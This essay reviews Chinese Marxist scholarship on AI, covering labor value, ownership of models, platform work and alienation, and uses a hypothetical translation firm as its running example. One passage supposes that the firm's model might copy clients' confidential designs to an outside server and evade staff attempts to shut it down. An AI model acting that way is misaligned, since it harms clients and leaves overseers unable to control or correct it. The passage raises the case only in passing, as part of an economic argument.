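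Yu thinks those who raise this challenge overlook the mental labor of the people who develop and run AI, mistake the disappearance of concrete labor in one workplace for the disappearance of abstract labor in society, and treat a means of production as a producer. These points show that production still involves workers. To account for a hypothetical firm with no workers, Yu turns to Marx's account of average profit, in which capital moves toward higher returns until profit rates even out.

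Suppose an automated firm spends 100 on constant capital and nothing on wages, while another firm spends 60 on constant capital and 20 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 20. The average rate of profit is 11 percent, a surplus of 20 on a total outlay of 180. If both firms earn that rate, the automated firm receives about 11 and the other about 9, although the second firm's workers produced all the surplus. A company with hardly any staff can therefore be very profitable without refuting Marx.

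But the automated firm gets its 11 by selling output worth 100 for 111, and Yu has just ruled out sales above value. Marx accepted in the third volume of *Capital* that individual prices depart from values, so Yu could have said that the surplus arises elsewhere and reaches the firm through its prices. But then no single company's accounts could count as evidence against the theory, however few people the company employed.

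Yu predicts that capitalism would collapse in a society entirely without workers, because AI can replace people as producers but not as consumers, and capital would be left selling to itself. The labor theory of value would then no longer apply. Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu (赵敏 and 王金秋, 2020) expected trouble well before that point. They argued in *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析* that intelligent production erodes the system of value on which capital rests. This led them to the testable prediction that capital has to restrict production and thereby holds the technology back.

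### Huang Zaisheng's defense

*Large Model Production and the Contemporary Interpretation of Marx's Labor Theory* (2023), by Huang Zaisheng, a professor at the National Defence University's political college, takes the new machines more seriously than Fan does. Huang sees a "production paradox" in which capitalism produces more wealth but less value as it automates. The article then examines three ways of dealing with AI agents.

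The British writer Larry Lohmann regards AI as an "interpretive machine", which breaks down and copies people's ability to interpret, much as earlier machines copied manual skill. On this view, Marx's account of machinery needs no revision. Huang agrees that the account still holds but thinks Lohmann is too conservative about the speed and depth of the change.

Supporters of a "new laborer" theory say that AI agents could create value because they could be hired, need their own necessities and buy things. Huang objects that labor and value are relations between people, and that with machine workers capitalism could continue forever without human beings. Huang presents the second point as an irony that counts against the theory, but it will trouble only readers who already expect capitalism to end. The point about relations is stronger, because an ox that pulls a plough also does useful work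 and eats, but does not exchange labor with the farmer's neighbors.

The American philosopher George Caffentzis argues that human labor, unlike a machine's work, creates value because people can refuse to do it. If value depended on skill or intelligence, he reasons, a sufficiently good machine would create it too, but no machine can go on strike. Huang answers that the power to refuse explains nothing when it is considered apart from social relations, and asks what use it would be to workers whom no one wants to hire.

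Huang classifies agents as "production proxies under human supervision" and part of constant capital, partly on technical grounds. Agents remain within what Huang calls the Turing machine paradigm and work by statistical prediction, while innovation, intuition and emotional decisions remain with people. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, innovation is a poor criterion for separating people from machines. Huang doesn't need that criterion, because the argument about social relations would rule out value creation by any machine, whatever its ability.

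### Chinese scholars who say that AI creates value

Wang Tianen and Jiao Chenghuan (王天恩 and 焦成焕, 2025) of Shanghai University argue in *劳动价值论发展的人工智能前沿* that AI can create value. They say that people used to objectify their creative abilities in machines, but with general AI they objectify creativity itself. A loom contains its designers' solution to one problem, whereas a general AI system can find solutions that its makers never had. They argue that such a machine therefore does more than return what people put into it. They present this as a development of the labor theory because the machine's creativity still comes from humans.

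Six months later, in the same journal, Wen Xu's *从大工业到大模型* (2025) gave the orthodox account. It divides a model into its core architecture, which it treats as fixed capital, and its changing data, which it treats as circulating capital. On this account, the "high added value" of the model's output consists of old value passed on from both, plus new value created by the living labor of digital workers. This shows how a Marxist can explain the value of the output without claiming that the machine creates any. It can't refute Wang Tianen and Jiao, because it assumes that only living labor creates new value.

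A better reply is that creativity isn't what makes labor a source of value. A porter who carries bricks for wages creates value, but a painter who paints for her own wall doesn't, however original the picture. Making a machine creative therefore doesn't make it a source of value. This is also a problem for orthodox writers who base their case on human creativity, because their argument would weaken with each new ability the machines gained.

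*人工智能时代的劳动价值论* (2024), an article on Marx's view of fixed capital as wealth, offers a milder revision, in which machinery "creates" value because of the labor congealed in it. Fan could agree if "creates" only means "passes on". The article's more original proposal is that free time would be the measure of the wealth in machines in a later society that produces in common, without exchanging labor.

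*人工智能视域下马克思劳动价值论错释的批判* (2026), a critique of misreadings of Marx's labor theory of value, argues that the logic of capital makes the replacement of workers look like value creation by machines. That may explain why the idea that machines create value is popular with investors, but Wang Tianen and Jiao reached it from Marx's concept of objectification.

### The comparison with Ricardo

David Ricardo, the English economist on whose work Marx built, also connected value with labor, but he divided capital differently. Fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, outlasts one round of production, while circulating capital, such as materials and wages, does not. In the translation firm, Ricardo would count both the translators' pay and the electricity bill as circulating capital. His scheme doesn't treat one of these expenses as the source of the surplus. Liu explains that for Ricardo profits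 fall only when wages rise, so Ricardo would see no reason for automation to lower the rate of profit to 5 percent.

Ricardo worried more about workers who lose their jobs to machines, as the dismissed translators did. He thought they could remain permanently unemployed unless, for example, the rich hired more servants or the state went to war. Marx, as Liu reads him, expected most displaced workers to be absorbed elsewhere, though the people hired would not always be the ones dismissed, because capital needs wage labor and the unemployed work for low wages. Liu adds that the US labor force grew by four million between the end of 2022 and September 2024. This is weak evidence that displaced workers found new jobs, since a labor force includes people looking for work and the figure predates the agents of 2026. Huang expects large-scale technological unemployment if agents surpass people, which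 is closer to Ricardo's view than to Liu's reading of Marx.

### What the claim leaves open

The claim that machines create no value implies no limit on what they can do, as Huang more or less concedes. The last part of the article considers a question from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would happen if machine workers were cheaper and more capable than people in every job. Huang allows that agents without consciousness might surpass human labor power in every area. Value would then gradually disappear while production continued. If agents became conscious, Huang would even accept the "new laborer" theory. The article describes an "AI capitalism" in which conscious agents are the wage laborers and people mainly supply data.

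Wang Shuixing writes that an AI system able to replace human labor completely could well form an anti-human "consciousness", and concludes that producers might not want to use such a system. The case of the translation firm suggests that they would, because the first firm to adopt the model earns 58 percent, while a competitor that holds back out of caution loses 13,000 yuan on every batch.

The firm's accounts also don't show what kind of system it has bought. The figures could be 90, 5 and 5 whether the model only translates the manuals or also copies clients' confidential designs to an outside server and evades the staff's attempts to shut it down.

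## Who owns the model and the knowledge inside it

A translation firm that replaced its staff with a large model would probably not own the model. It would pay a developer by the page, and the dismissed translators may have written some of the text used to train the model. Chinese Marxists use Marx's concept of general intellect to discuss who should control the knowledge in such models. Many blame private ownership and argue that China's system can use that knowledge to benefit everyone.

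### General intellect

Marx wrote about general intellect in his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, in a passage later called the "Fragment on Machines". He noted that railways and telegraphs are human products, knowledge turned into things. Their spread, he wrote, shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production". The output of a handloom depends mostly on the weaver's skill. With a power loom, the weaver minds the machine, and output depends more on mechanics and metallurgy, which many people worked out over generations. The mill owner profits from this knowledge without having produced it.

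The phrase "general intellect" predates Marx. Matteo Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* quotes William Thompson, who wrote in 1824 that men stunted the general intellect of the whole community by keeping their knowledge from women.

Marx expected this development to undermine capitalism. Production would depend more on shared knowledge and less on hours of work, but those hours would remain the measure of wealth under capitalism. Once machines did most of the work, people could measure wealth by their free time instead.

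The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno objected that Marx had neglected the forms general intellect takes in living people, such as imagination, ethical leanings and the ability to talk things over. This matters for ownership because an employer can buy a machine but can only hire a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, Chen Junkun (2025) answers that intelligent machines now reproduce the behavior Virno attributed only to people. Chen, who works at the same Fudan institute as Wen Xu, calls AI the "contemporary objectified form of general intellect".

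A large model fits Marx's description better than a locomotive in one respect, since developers train it on what people have written about almost everything. But it contains little knowledge that was never written down, such as how a particular fisherman reads the water. Marx was also describing the general intellect of a whole society, which would include its schools and laboratories, so one company's model is at most a part of it.

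In the article that the Marxism Research Network posted in English in March 2026, Chen also objects to much of this discussion. Chen argues that Marx was studying machinery as fixed capital, meaning machinery that brings its owner a profit, and that treating general intellect as "a pure problem of the philosophy of technology" leaves out the capitalist relations of production that were Marx's subject. On this reading, the important fact about a model is that a company owns it and can use it to command other people's work. Pointing out that the model holds a great deal of knowledge isn't enough, because a public library does too. The objection applies to parts of Chen's own article, which discusses at length whether AI blurs the line between people and things.

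### Huang Zaisheng's "AI capitalism"

Huang Zaisheng discusses owners in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the New Domain of Value Movement in Digital Capitalism* (2024), which argues that digital capitalism is turning into "AI capitalism". Wen takes the same term from *Inhuman Power*, a 2019 book by the Western Marxists Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff.

Huang's account starts with platforms fencing off the data their users produced. Huang calls this "data enclosure", after the landlords who enclosed common fields. Large models need more data than this supplies. Huang cites unnamed reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 45 terabytes of text, as much as 450,000 years of People's Daily. (OpenAI says 45 terabytes was the size of the raw web text, most of which it filtered out before training.) Labelling is expensive, and privacy rules limit what companies can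 collect, so they increasingly generate synthetic data. Huang reports a forecast by "some organizations" that 60 percent of the data for training large models would be synthetic by 2024, but was writing too early to check it. In Huang's view, synthetic data lets capital depend less on the people who used to supply and label real data.

The owner then rents the model out, charging customers by the number of requests and the amount of computation. Older AI systems each did one job, such as recognizing faces, but a single large model can serve many industries. A translation firm that rents the model has no model of its own to fall back on if the owner cuts it off or triples the price, unlike a mill, which can keep using a loom it has bought even if the loom's maker goes out of business.

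Huang concludes that digital capital now monopolizes the "means of cognition", the tools with which people find things out and produce knowledge. Few companies can afford to build a leading model. By Huang's figures, one training run for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 14.8 days on a cluster with 10,000 graphics chips. Huang thinks computing power is becoming more important in this competition and data less so, and compares AI start-ups to barnacles on the hulls of big technology companies. Huang also writes that platforms had already deprived ordinary users of rights in what they posted, and that generative AI now does something similar to professional authors and artists by imitating their work faster than copyright law can respond.

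Crowd workers take on small jobs through online platforms. Huang expects those who do simple tasks on sites like Amazon Mechanical Turk to lose their work, and freelancers with unusual skills on sites like Upwork to earn more because AI will take over the tedious parts. To support the first prediction, Huang cites "existing research" in which ChatGPT labelled tweets more accurately than people for less than $0.003 each, about a twentieth of the cost on Mechanical Turk. This is good evidence that employers have a motive to switch, though it doesn't show how many have. The evidence that skilled freelancers will earn more is weaker. Huang cites a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that 75 percent of knowledge workers will use applications built on such models every day by 2030, but the forecast doesn't cover their pay.

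### The socialist-application thesis

Huang ends by calling for "digital socialism". Cheng Meng wants public ownership to free the general intellect, and Chen expects the time that AI saves to become free time under socialism. All three rely on the thesis of socialist application, which holds that the same technology has different effects under socialist and capitalist relations. Yang Tianyu argues for it in detail in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, which the Marxism Research Network posted in April 2026.

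Yang starts from Marx's remark that machinery is no more an economic category than the ox that draws the plough. How people use machinery is a separate matter and depends on who owns it. Yang infers that AI in itself does not make incomes more unequal. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (刘伟兵 and 李文博, 2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, an article on the liberation of labor in the age of AI, add that the mathematics of deep learning is the same whoever develops the model.

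That is true of the mathematics but less so of a finished model. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo themselves write that capitalists impose their aims on users through algorithms, and Wen says that the selection of training data already favors digital capital. Suppose a company that sells advertising trains a chatbot to keep people talking. If the state takes over the company, the chatbot will keep doing this until someone retrains it. A change of owner doesn't undo what the previous owner built in. Whether it would make an AI system easier to control is a separate question.

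The second premise is that ownership determines who gains. Yang cites the economist Thomas Piketty and others, who found that the large public share of China's wealth slowed the growth of inequality compared with the United States. This only partly supports the premise, since inequality in China still grew.

Yang then argues that capitalist countries cannot fix the problem, because every remedy reduces profits. One French proposal would have cut the working week from 39 hours to 33 and wages by only 5 percent, creating two million jobs. Each hour of work would have cost employers about 12 percent more, and France never adopted the plan. Basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would require higher taxes. Firms would respond by automating more, leaving the state with more unemployed people to support. But these obstacles can sometimes be overcome. France cut its legal working week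 to 35 hours around 2000, and Yang acknowledges that workers in industrial countries won a reduction from about 80 hours to 40 over two centuries. Yang replies that AI scatters workers and weakens their unions, so they may not be able to win such a reduction again.

The last premise is that China is different, because public ownership plays the leading role there and the Communist Party can also give orders to private firms. Yang proposes a basic income funded by the profits of state firms. Citizens would receive it as a return on capital they already own, and taxes would hardly need to rise. Yang reports that nearly half of state capital budget spending already goes to social security and other public needs.

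Yang doesn't say how large the basic income would be. For 1.4 billion people, 1,000 yuan a month would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, roughly an eighth of China's GDP. In the theory Yang uses, automation also shrinks the surplus that firms, including state firms, can share. If most of the gains went to private AI developers instead of state firms, the state would have to tax those developers, and Yang argues that taxing firms is self-defeating.

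Wen applies the thesis to large models. A model serves the whole society as infrastructure, much as a railway does, but a private company may own it and charge rent. Wen calls this the main contradiction of digital society and says that digital capitalism cannot overcome it. Wen writes that "Chinese modernization" has "changed" (改变) the contradiction and put people ahead of capital, but does not say that it has resolved the contradiction. Wen wants China to make full use of digital capital's positive functions while gradually removing its bad effects. Wen also presents it as a current fact that China's people share the wealth that data creates, but offers no figures on who receives it.

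### China's private firms and open models

Many of China's best-known models belong to private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders around the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites Stanford University figures that put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese level. The gap suggests that private capital plays a much smaller part in China, though it doesn't mean that Chinese AI is mostly public. The Chinese investors still expect a return, and their companies are capital by Marx's definition.

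The state does own some of what these companies need. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo describe the program "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), which uses a network built by the state-owned China Mobile to send data from eastern China to data centers in the west. They claim that such projects have broken capital's monopoly over core technology. A public network can limit what companies charge for access, but it doesn't make the companies themselves public. So the contradiction Wen describes exists in China too, although the government there has more ways to intervene.

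Open models are a better reason for optimism. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with enough computing power can copy the model and run it. The translation firm could then keep its model even if the developer closed down. DeepSeek has published weights, and in 2025 it also released some of its software for running models efficiently, including tools for matrix multiplication and passing data between chips. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo see this as the beginning of a "collective intellect" (集体智力), in which workers share what they know without going through capital. They compare it with Marx's cooperative factories, whose workers were their own capitalists.

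The free release of DeepSeek's models is hard to reconcile with Huang's picture of a few companies that keep the means of cognition to themselves. But it doesn't support the socialist-application thesis much either, because DeepSeek is a private company, and the American company Meta had already published the weights of its Llama models. Private owners may have commercial reasons for giving models away, and they can stop doing so.

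Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo accept that open source is not enough. The largest companies, they argue, still have the most data, computing power and customers, and can absorb what others share. Huang's point about computing power still applies, because a free copy of a large model is of little use to someone who can't afford the chips to run it. Liu and Li propose bringing data and algorithms into social ownership, with the state coordinating research through what Chinese officials call the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). But that would put the state in charge, unlike in Marx's cooperative factories, which the workers ran themselves. The article doesn't explain how programmers or users would get a say.

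### Platform work and layoffs

Yang accepts that AI makes work more flexible and fragmented in China, as it does elsewhere, but argues that Chinese owners are "objectively unable" to shift the risks onto workers. As evidence, Yang cites a campaign by the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official union body, which set up wage talks at 12 leading platforms covering 17.8 million workers. The campaign shows that the authorities can get platforms to negotiate, but Yang gives no wages from before and after, so it is unclear what the workers gained. Delivery riders on a platform that holds wage talks may still earn too little per order, so Yang's conclusion goes far beyond this evidence.

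Te Li (2026) is less confident in *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the 'General Intellect'*. He teaches economics at Yunnan Open University and published the article in April in *Monthly Review*, an American socialist magazine. He writes that food delivery workers and ride-hailing drivers struggle to get employee status, social security and injury protection. Algorithms plan their routes, time each delivery and sometimes rate them in ways that affect their future work. Te Li calls this a new form of capital's domination over labor. He doesn't exempt China, though much of the research he cites is from 2015 to 2020 and concerns other countries.

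Te Li also believes that socialism provides the basis for a solution, but most of the measures he describes have yet to be carried out. He proposes a legal category between employee and freelancer, a security fund paid for jointly by platforms, government and workers, and committees in which workers review the algorithms that manage them. If the Chinese system already protected platform workers as well as Yang suggests, it would hardly need these reforms. The proposals are also more practical than Yang's basic income, because a committee that could make a platform allow more time per delivery would help riders even if the platform's ownership stayed the same.

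Evidence on layoffs is scarcer. Yang concedes that there is no clear proof that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. But the interviews at Chinese online shops described earlier found that AI could take over routine customer questions, so those shops have the same reason to cut staff as shops anywhere. Yang answers that the party could order all firms to shorten the working day if unemployment rose. Even if it has that power, the party might not use it against firms it also wants to compete abroad.

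Te Li expects AI to eventually bring a "civilization of general intellect labor", with a working week of 20 to 30 hours or less. Machines would do the standardized work, and people would keep innovation, complex decisions and emotional communication. Some of the article's evidence was already out of date when the article was published. Te Li quotes a 2020 World Economic Forum forecast that automation would eliminate 85 million jobs and create 97 million by 2025, without asking whether it came true.

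### A revival of Marxist economics?

Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, thinks that AI is giving Marxist economics in China "a mighty boost". He argues this in *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, published in German on September 30, 2026. Two years earlier, an economics professor at a leading Chinese university had told him that most colleagues paid only lip service to Marxism.

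Varoufakis reports that Chinese Marxists had long feared a "rent trap", in which competition pushes down profits in industry, investors buy property and other assets that yield rent instead, prices rise, and industry declines. The collapse of the property developer Evergrande looked like the start of one. In early 2025 several of these economists told him that China's trade surplus resulted from "a vicious class war" against Chinese and Western workers. Their description of China is very different from Yang's and Wen's.

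They now see a way out through automation. Varoufakis says that American companies mostly rent out AI agents as services, while Chinese firms put AI into manufacturing robots, and even small manufacturers can get the software cheaply. The argument is that if the labor needed to make goods falls to almost nothing in every industry at once, goods will become abundant and lose their exchange value. Wealth would then stop flowing into property, and China would no longer have to export. A capitalist economy could not survive this, but China's state could keep automating "without fear of falling profits".

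The argument depends largely on industries automating "at once". If some automate years before others, prices and profits will fall unevenly, and private manufacturers will go bankrupt in the meantime unless the state supports them. Cheap software also doesn't make robots, land or raw materials cheap, and their owners can still charge for them. The state might be willing to bear the losses for a long time, but Varoufakis himself calls the Chinese system "state-capitalist", and such a state may have its own reasons to protect profits.

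Varoufakis, a senior research fellow at Fudan University, also has thin evidence for a revival. He relies mostly on conversations with economists he doesn't name, and gives no count of publications, courses or jobs. State grants for Marxism were already growing between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so an increase in Marxist writing about AI needn't mean that anyone has turned to Marxism because of AI. Varoufakis is unsure whether the Chinese state would use the new abundance to let people flourish and then itself wither away, or whether a "parasitic elite" would use AI to enrich itself.

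## Alienation from work, from others and from one's own thinking

A few translators kept their jobs when their firm adopted a large language model, and they now spend their days correcting its drafts. Chinese Marxists use the theory of alienation from Marx's 1844 manuscripts to describe such work. They disagree about whether AI relieves or deepens alienation, and whether the software or its owner is to blame.

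### The four forms

Marx held that wage workers are alienated from their product, their own activity, their "species-being" (类本质) and other people. Chinese authors still use this list, and *数字时代背景下的劳动异化及其消解路径* (2025) applies it to digital labor in general. One translator at the firm used to write her translations from scratch. Now the software sends her a manual one sentence at a time, already translated, and she fixes the mistakes.

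The firm owns the finished manual, as it did before. It also owns her corrections, which it passes to the model's developer as training data. A year later the model makes fewer mistakes and the firm pays her less per page. She is alienated from her product in Marx's sense, because her own work has become a power over her that grows as she does the work better.

Marx wrote that workers deny themselves in alienated activity instead of affirming themselves, and that they avoid it like the plague once nothing compels them to do it. The translator used to decide which chapter to start with and when to look something up. Now the software selects each sentence and times her, and she would stop if she could afford to.

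Marx used "species-being" to mean what distinguishes people from animals, above all "free conscious activity". Translation can be such an activity, for example when a translator spends ten minutes choosing between two words because she cares which is right. If she translates only to pay the rent, this distinctively human ability has become a means of staying alive. Chinese scholars' worries about AI's effect on independent thinking are mostly about this alienation from species-being.

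Alienation from other people follows from the other forms of alienation. If her product and her working day don't belong to her, they belong to someone else, whose interests are opposed to hers. She also competes with her colleagues for assignments. When a passage was unclear, she used to phone the engineer who wrote the manual, but now the model generates a plausible interpretation instead.

On Marx's account, however, she was alienated before the model arrived, because she worked for wages on manuals that someone else owned. Anyone who blames AI for alienation has to show that it worsens existing alienation or creates a new kind.

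### Objectification, exploitation and dependence

Suppose the translator has spent years compiling a glossary of engineering terms. She has objectified her skill in it, but it is not alienated as long as she keeps it for her own use. It becomes alienated if the firm takes it and uses it to replace her, because the product of her work then becomes a power over her.

Wang Shuixing (王水兴, 2022) relies on this distinction in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"*, which calls AI a "new confirmation" (新确证) of human nature and denies that it is a "new alienation". *审思与扬弃* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by separating alienation from objectification. It treats the machine's intelligence as a set of computable attributes that people gave it, and therefore as proof of human powers.

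The distinction between objectification and alienation is sound, but it can't show that AI is harmless, because Marx thought every alienated product was also an objectified one. Power looms, for example, confirmed their designers' ingenuity but also ruined the handloom weavers.

Exploitation is about who gets the surplus, and Marx measured it in hours of work. If a firm paid a translator the full value her work added, it would no longer be exploiting her, but she would still be correcting sentences at a pace set by software. *数字资本主义的异化劳动批判的哲学方法论探本* (Liu Huaiyu and Lü Xinyi, 刘怀玉 and 吕欣忆, 2024) treats workers' subordination to technology and the seizure of what they produce as separate processes.

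Other authors move between exploitation and alienation without saying so. Yang describes a factory in which a smart wristwatch records an operator's movements, rates their efficiency and adjusts their workload. Yang presents this as a way to extract more surplus value, which is exploitation. But the watch also stops the operator from deciding when to slow down, which would be alienating even if the factory shared out all its profits.

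Dependence on a tool becomes alienation when the tool, or whoever controls it, starts to direct the person who depends on it. A translator who can't work without her glasses is dependent on them but not alienated by them, because they don't choose her sentences or report her speed to her firm. Similarly, someone who can no longer find the way without a phone has lost a skill but still chooses the destination.

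### Whether AI relieves alienated labor

Kong Jiangyan (孔姜艳, 2024), of Southeast University's school of Marxism, argues in *ChatGPT热潮下异化劳动理论再思考* that ChatGPT eases alienated labor but cannot end it. According to Kong, ChatGPT eases alienation by shortening the labor time that society needs for a given task. But it cannot "at present" upgrade itself, so any one version has only a limited effect on how society produces.

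Both halves of the argument have problems. Spending less time per page doesn't shorten the translator's day if the firm sends her three times as many pages. The reason given for why alienation will persist depends on the limits of 2024 software, and would no longer hold if models learned to upgrade themselves. Marx wouldn't have needed that reason, because in his theory labor would remain alienated as long as some people worked for others who owned the model, even if it could upgrade itself.

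Wang Tianen, the Shanghai University philosopher who thinks AI can create value, is more hopeful. In *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* (2024) he argues that repetition makes labor lose its meaning. As AI takes over repetitive work, people can turn to creative activity, and labor may become what Marx called life's prime want.

The translator's case is the opposite, since the model took over the drafting, which she enjoyed, and left her the checking. Whether AI removes the dull or the interesting part of a job depends on which tasks the software does well and which are cheapest for the employer to hand over. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo allow for both outcomes, saying that AI provides technical preparation for the liberation of labor but also shrinks the room for living labor and produces a new type of alienated labor.

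Yang gives the most concrete account of how work gets worse. Some scholars, whom Yang does not name, say that people who work with AI set the goals, supply the resources and check the results, while the AI divides up the task, picks the tools and tracks progress. Yang replies that only a small group of highly skilled engineers works this way, and that most workers wait for a platform to push tasks to them. Where an intelligent system schedules production or inspects quality, Yang writes, the system organizes the work and people are "demoted" to carrying out its instructions, assisting it or keeping it running.

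Yang adds a comparison with the flexible factories of the late twentieth century, which still needed experienced workers with several skills to direct production from a dispatch room. Software that learns from live data can now do the directing. The remaining workers each handle one standardized fragment and cannot see the whole, as when a translator receives one sentence of a manual without the diagram it refers to. As a result, they lose their sense of what the work is for.

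Yang does not count how many workers set goals and how many only carry them out, and the proportions may be changing. The manager in an earlier example, who left an AI agent to rebuild the billing software, set a goal that would once have required a team. As agents become cheaper, more people could work like that manager. Yang's objection still holds, however, for workers who have no authority to decide what the firm should do, even if they can instruct an agent.

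Workers similarly lose what they produce when labor becomes computing power, as Wen describes. In his account, digital capital has turned the exchange between people and machines into the production of models. The translator's corrections fit this account well, because they become part of the next version of the model, where she can neither use them nor take them back.

In *ChatGPT 基于马克思科技伦理观的反思*, Wang Weiping and Liao Yangmei (王维平 and 廖扬眉, 2025) distinguish the alienation of people from the alienation of technology itself, which they attribute to the logic of capital. The second idea could mean that a technology is turned against a purpose it could have served. For example, a model that records every correction could teach a beginner to translate, but a firm might use those records to time its staff.

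Wang and Liao also think that ChatGPT can liberate people, and they advise readers neither to worship it nor to panic. They write that it will never become humanity's master "because it is always a human tool". But something that is always true of ChatGPT can't explain why it sometimes alienates people and sometimes frees them. The difference must depend on who uses it and how, as their remarks about capital also suggest.

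### Thinking for oneself

Tan Yong, of Lanzhou University, gives the fullest account of what AI does to the mind. His article *ChatGPT对实现人民美好生活形成的挑战及其应对策略* (谭, 2024) is about the "better life" the party has promised the Chinese people. He borrows the Polish Marxist Adam Schaff's distinction between objective alienation, in which people's creations come to rule them, and subjective alienation, in which people feel estranged from themselves and others.

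Tan argues that ChatGPT worsens both kinds because it replaces mental labor, whereas the machines Marx knew replaced physical labor. Until ChatGPT, he writes, only people could produce intellectual work, and they confirmed who they were by doing it. Simple literature reviews and routine code have now lost much of their worth. Teachers, editors and lawyers know that software might replace them at any time, so they begin to doubt themselves while they still have their jobs. In *社会加速下ChatGPT引发的主体新异化与数字命运共同体构建*, Ma Junfeng and Wen Zhaolun (马俊峰 and 温兆伦, 2024) make the related claim that estrangement from the results of their work lowers people's sense of their own worth.

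Tan also draws on Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technology makes people see everything, including themselves, as stock to be ordered and used. Tan thinks ChatGPT strengthens this habit because people increasingly think through a system whose workings they can't see. Tan's other source is Herbert Marcuse, who described "one-dimensional" people who can affirm the existing order but no longer imagine a different one. Tan expects people who leave their thinking to ChatGPT to lose the judgment they would need to escape that condition.

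This part of the argument doesn't depend on who owns ChatGPT, since a student using a state-owned chatbot at a public university could stop thinking just as easily. Tan wants the state to lead AI development to overcome the logic of capital, but to protect people's minds he recommends artistic thinking and Heidegger's questioning of technology, which he believes ChatGPT cannot replace.

Xiao Feng warns of "knowledge alienation" in *生成式大模型与知识异化探析* (2024), in which knowers are "disabled", content is "distorted" and knowledge loses its value. He also credits large models with improving people's intellectual work. Huang Shanshan and Guo Chunxi write of an "intellectual fetishism" in *智能机器的异化危机与批判向度* (2024). Marx used "fetishism" for the illusion that commodities have value by nature rather than through relations between people. In Huang and Guo's version, the machine seems to be the thinking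 subject, and intellectual workers lose their standing as free thinkers.

Much of this describes dependence. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot has lost an ability, but so far nobody has gained power over her. Zheng Yongnian (郑永年, 2025), a political scientist who does not base his argument on Marx's concept of alienation, links dependence to power in *人工智能时代的社会秩序*. He argues that the misuse of AI damages people's own intelligence, and he connects this to the fact that control of the technology is highly concentrated while its users are scattered. In his account, the result is a society of herders and herded, in which AI gradually becomes the sheepdog.

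### Other people

Marx's fourth form of alienation gets less attention, and the writing on it is more speculative. Tan expects people to compete to produce more with ChatGPT. He also borrows the "achievement subject" from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who thinks that people now exploit themselves without a boss forcing them to. Such a person would spend long evenings talking to ChatGPT to outdo the previous day's results.

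In *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (胡大平 and 王晓春, 2026) of Nanjing University describe a society in which people constantly watch one another and automated systems produce meanings as well as goods. They write that relations between people come to have pressure but no density. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* (2025) adds that virtual contact displaces in-person meetings. But people can also use the time AI saves them to see friends, so the effects need to be measured to determine whether AI weakens or strengthens relationships.

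### "New alienation" before ChatGPT

The idea that intelligent machines bring a "new alienation" (新异化) predates ChatGPT. Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, published an article on it in Chinese in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学) in December 2020. His English article *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022) describes AI as "a new external alien force". He writes that people are becoming the "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed intelligent social system.

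The newest element in Sun's account is the "digital poor", people whom intelligent systems have pushed out of work altogether, leaving their lives empty and absurd. Marx's four forms of alienation start from someone who has a job. The translators the firm dismissed have no working day to be alienated from, and the firm isn't exploiting them either. If AI made many people unnecessary to production, Marx's list would leave out the worst part of their situation.

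In a 2022 article, Wang Shuixing cites Sun's Chinese article and rejects its conclusion. He lists "new alienation" with the "singularity" and the "end of humanity" as "doomsday" talk, though he grants that such warnings help society stay sober about technology. In his view, any new alienation is only an interlude in history, and "rather than AI alienating people, it is capital that alienates them".

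Other authors kept the phrase "new alienation" (新异化) but applied it to capital. In *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* (2022), published the same year as Wang's article, Xiao used it for kinds of labor that arise when digital technology becomes capital, such as "voluntary forced labor" (主动性受迫劳动). Ma and Wen Zhaolun use it for ChatGPT's effect on the human subject, and want society to go beyond the logic of digital capital. In *人工智能时代知识新异化及其政治经济学批判* (2024), Hu Fang and Liu Tingting apply it to knowledge that commerce has broken into fragments. These later versions mostly omit Sun's domineering system.

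### What studies of workers have found

Tan cites three theorists to support his claim that ChatGPT increases anxiety. Ulrich Beck wrote that people in a "risk society" live in fear, Hartmut Rosa connected depression with the speeding up of modern life, and Han wrote about competition with oneself. Tan argues that ChatGPT increases risk, speed and competition, so it must also increase anxiety. He also cites the call by prominent technologists to pause the training of more powerful systems as a sign that people see ChatGPT as a danger they can't yet control. None of this evidence measures anyone's anxiety before and after they started using ChatGPT.

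One study that did measure wellbeing, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), used a long-running German survey to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella found no significant damage to mental health or life satisfaction, although workers who reported using AI themselves were slightly less satisfied. The data end in 2020, so the study can't show how people feel about working with a large model. It still weakens the assumption that each new wave of AI must make workers more anxious.

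The evidence about skills is more worrying. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before its introduction. The study was observational, so some other change during those months may explain the drop.

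In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. But developers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code. These results support Tan's concern about lost practice, but not his suggestion that using the technology in itself causes the loss.

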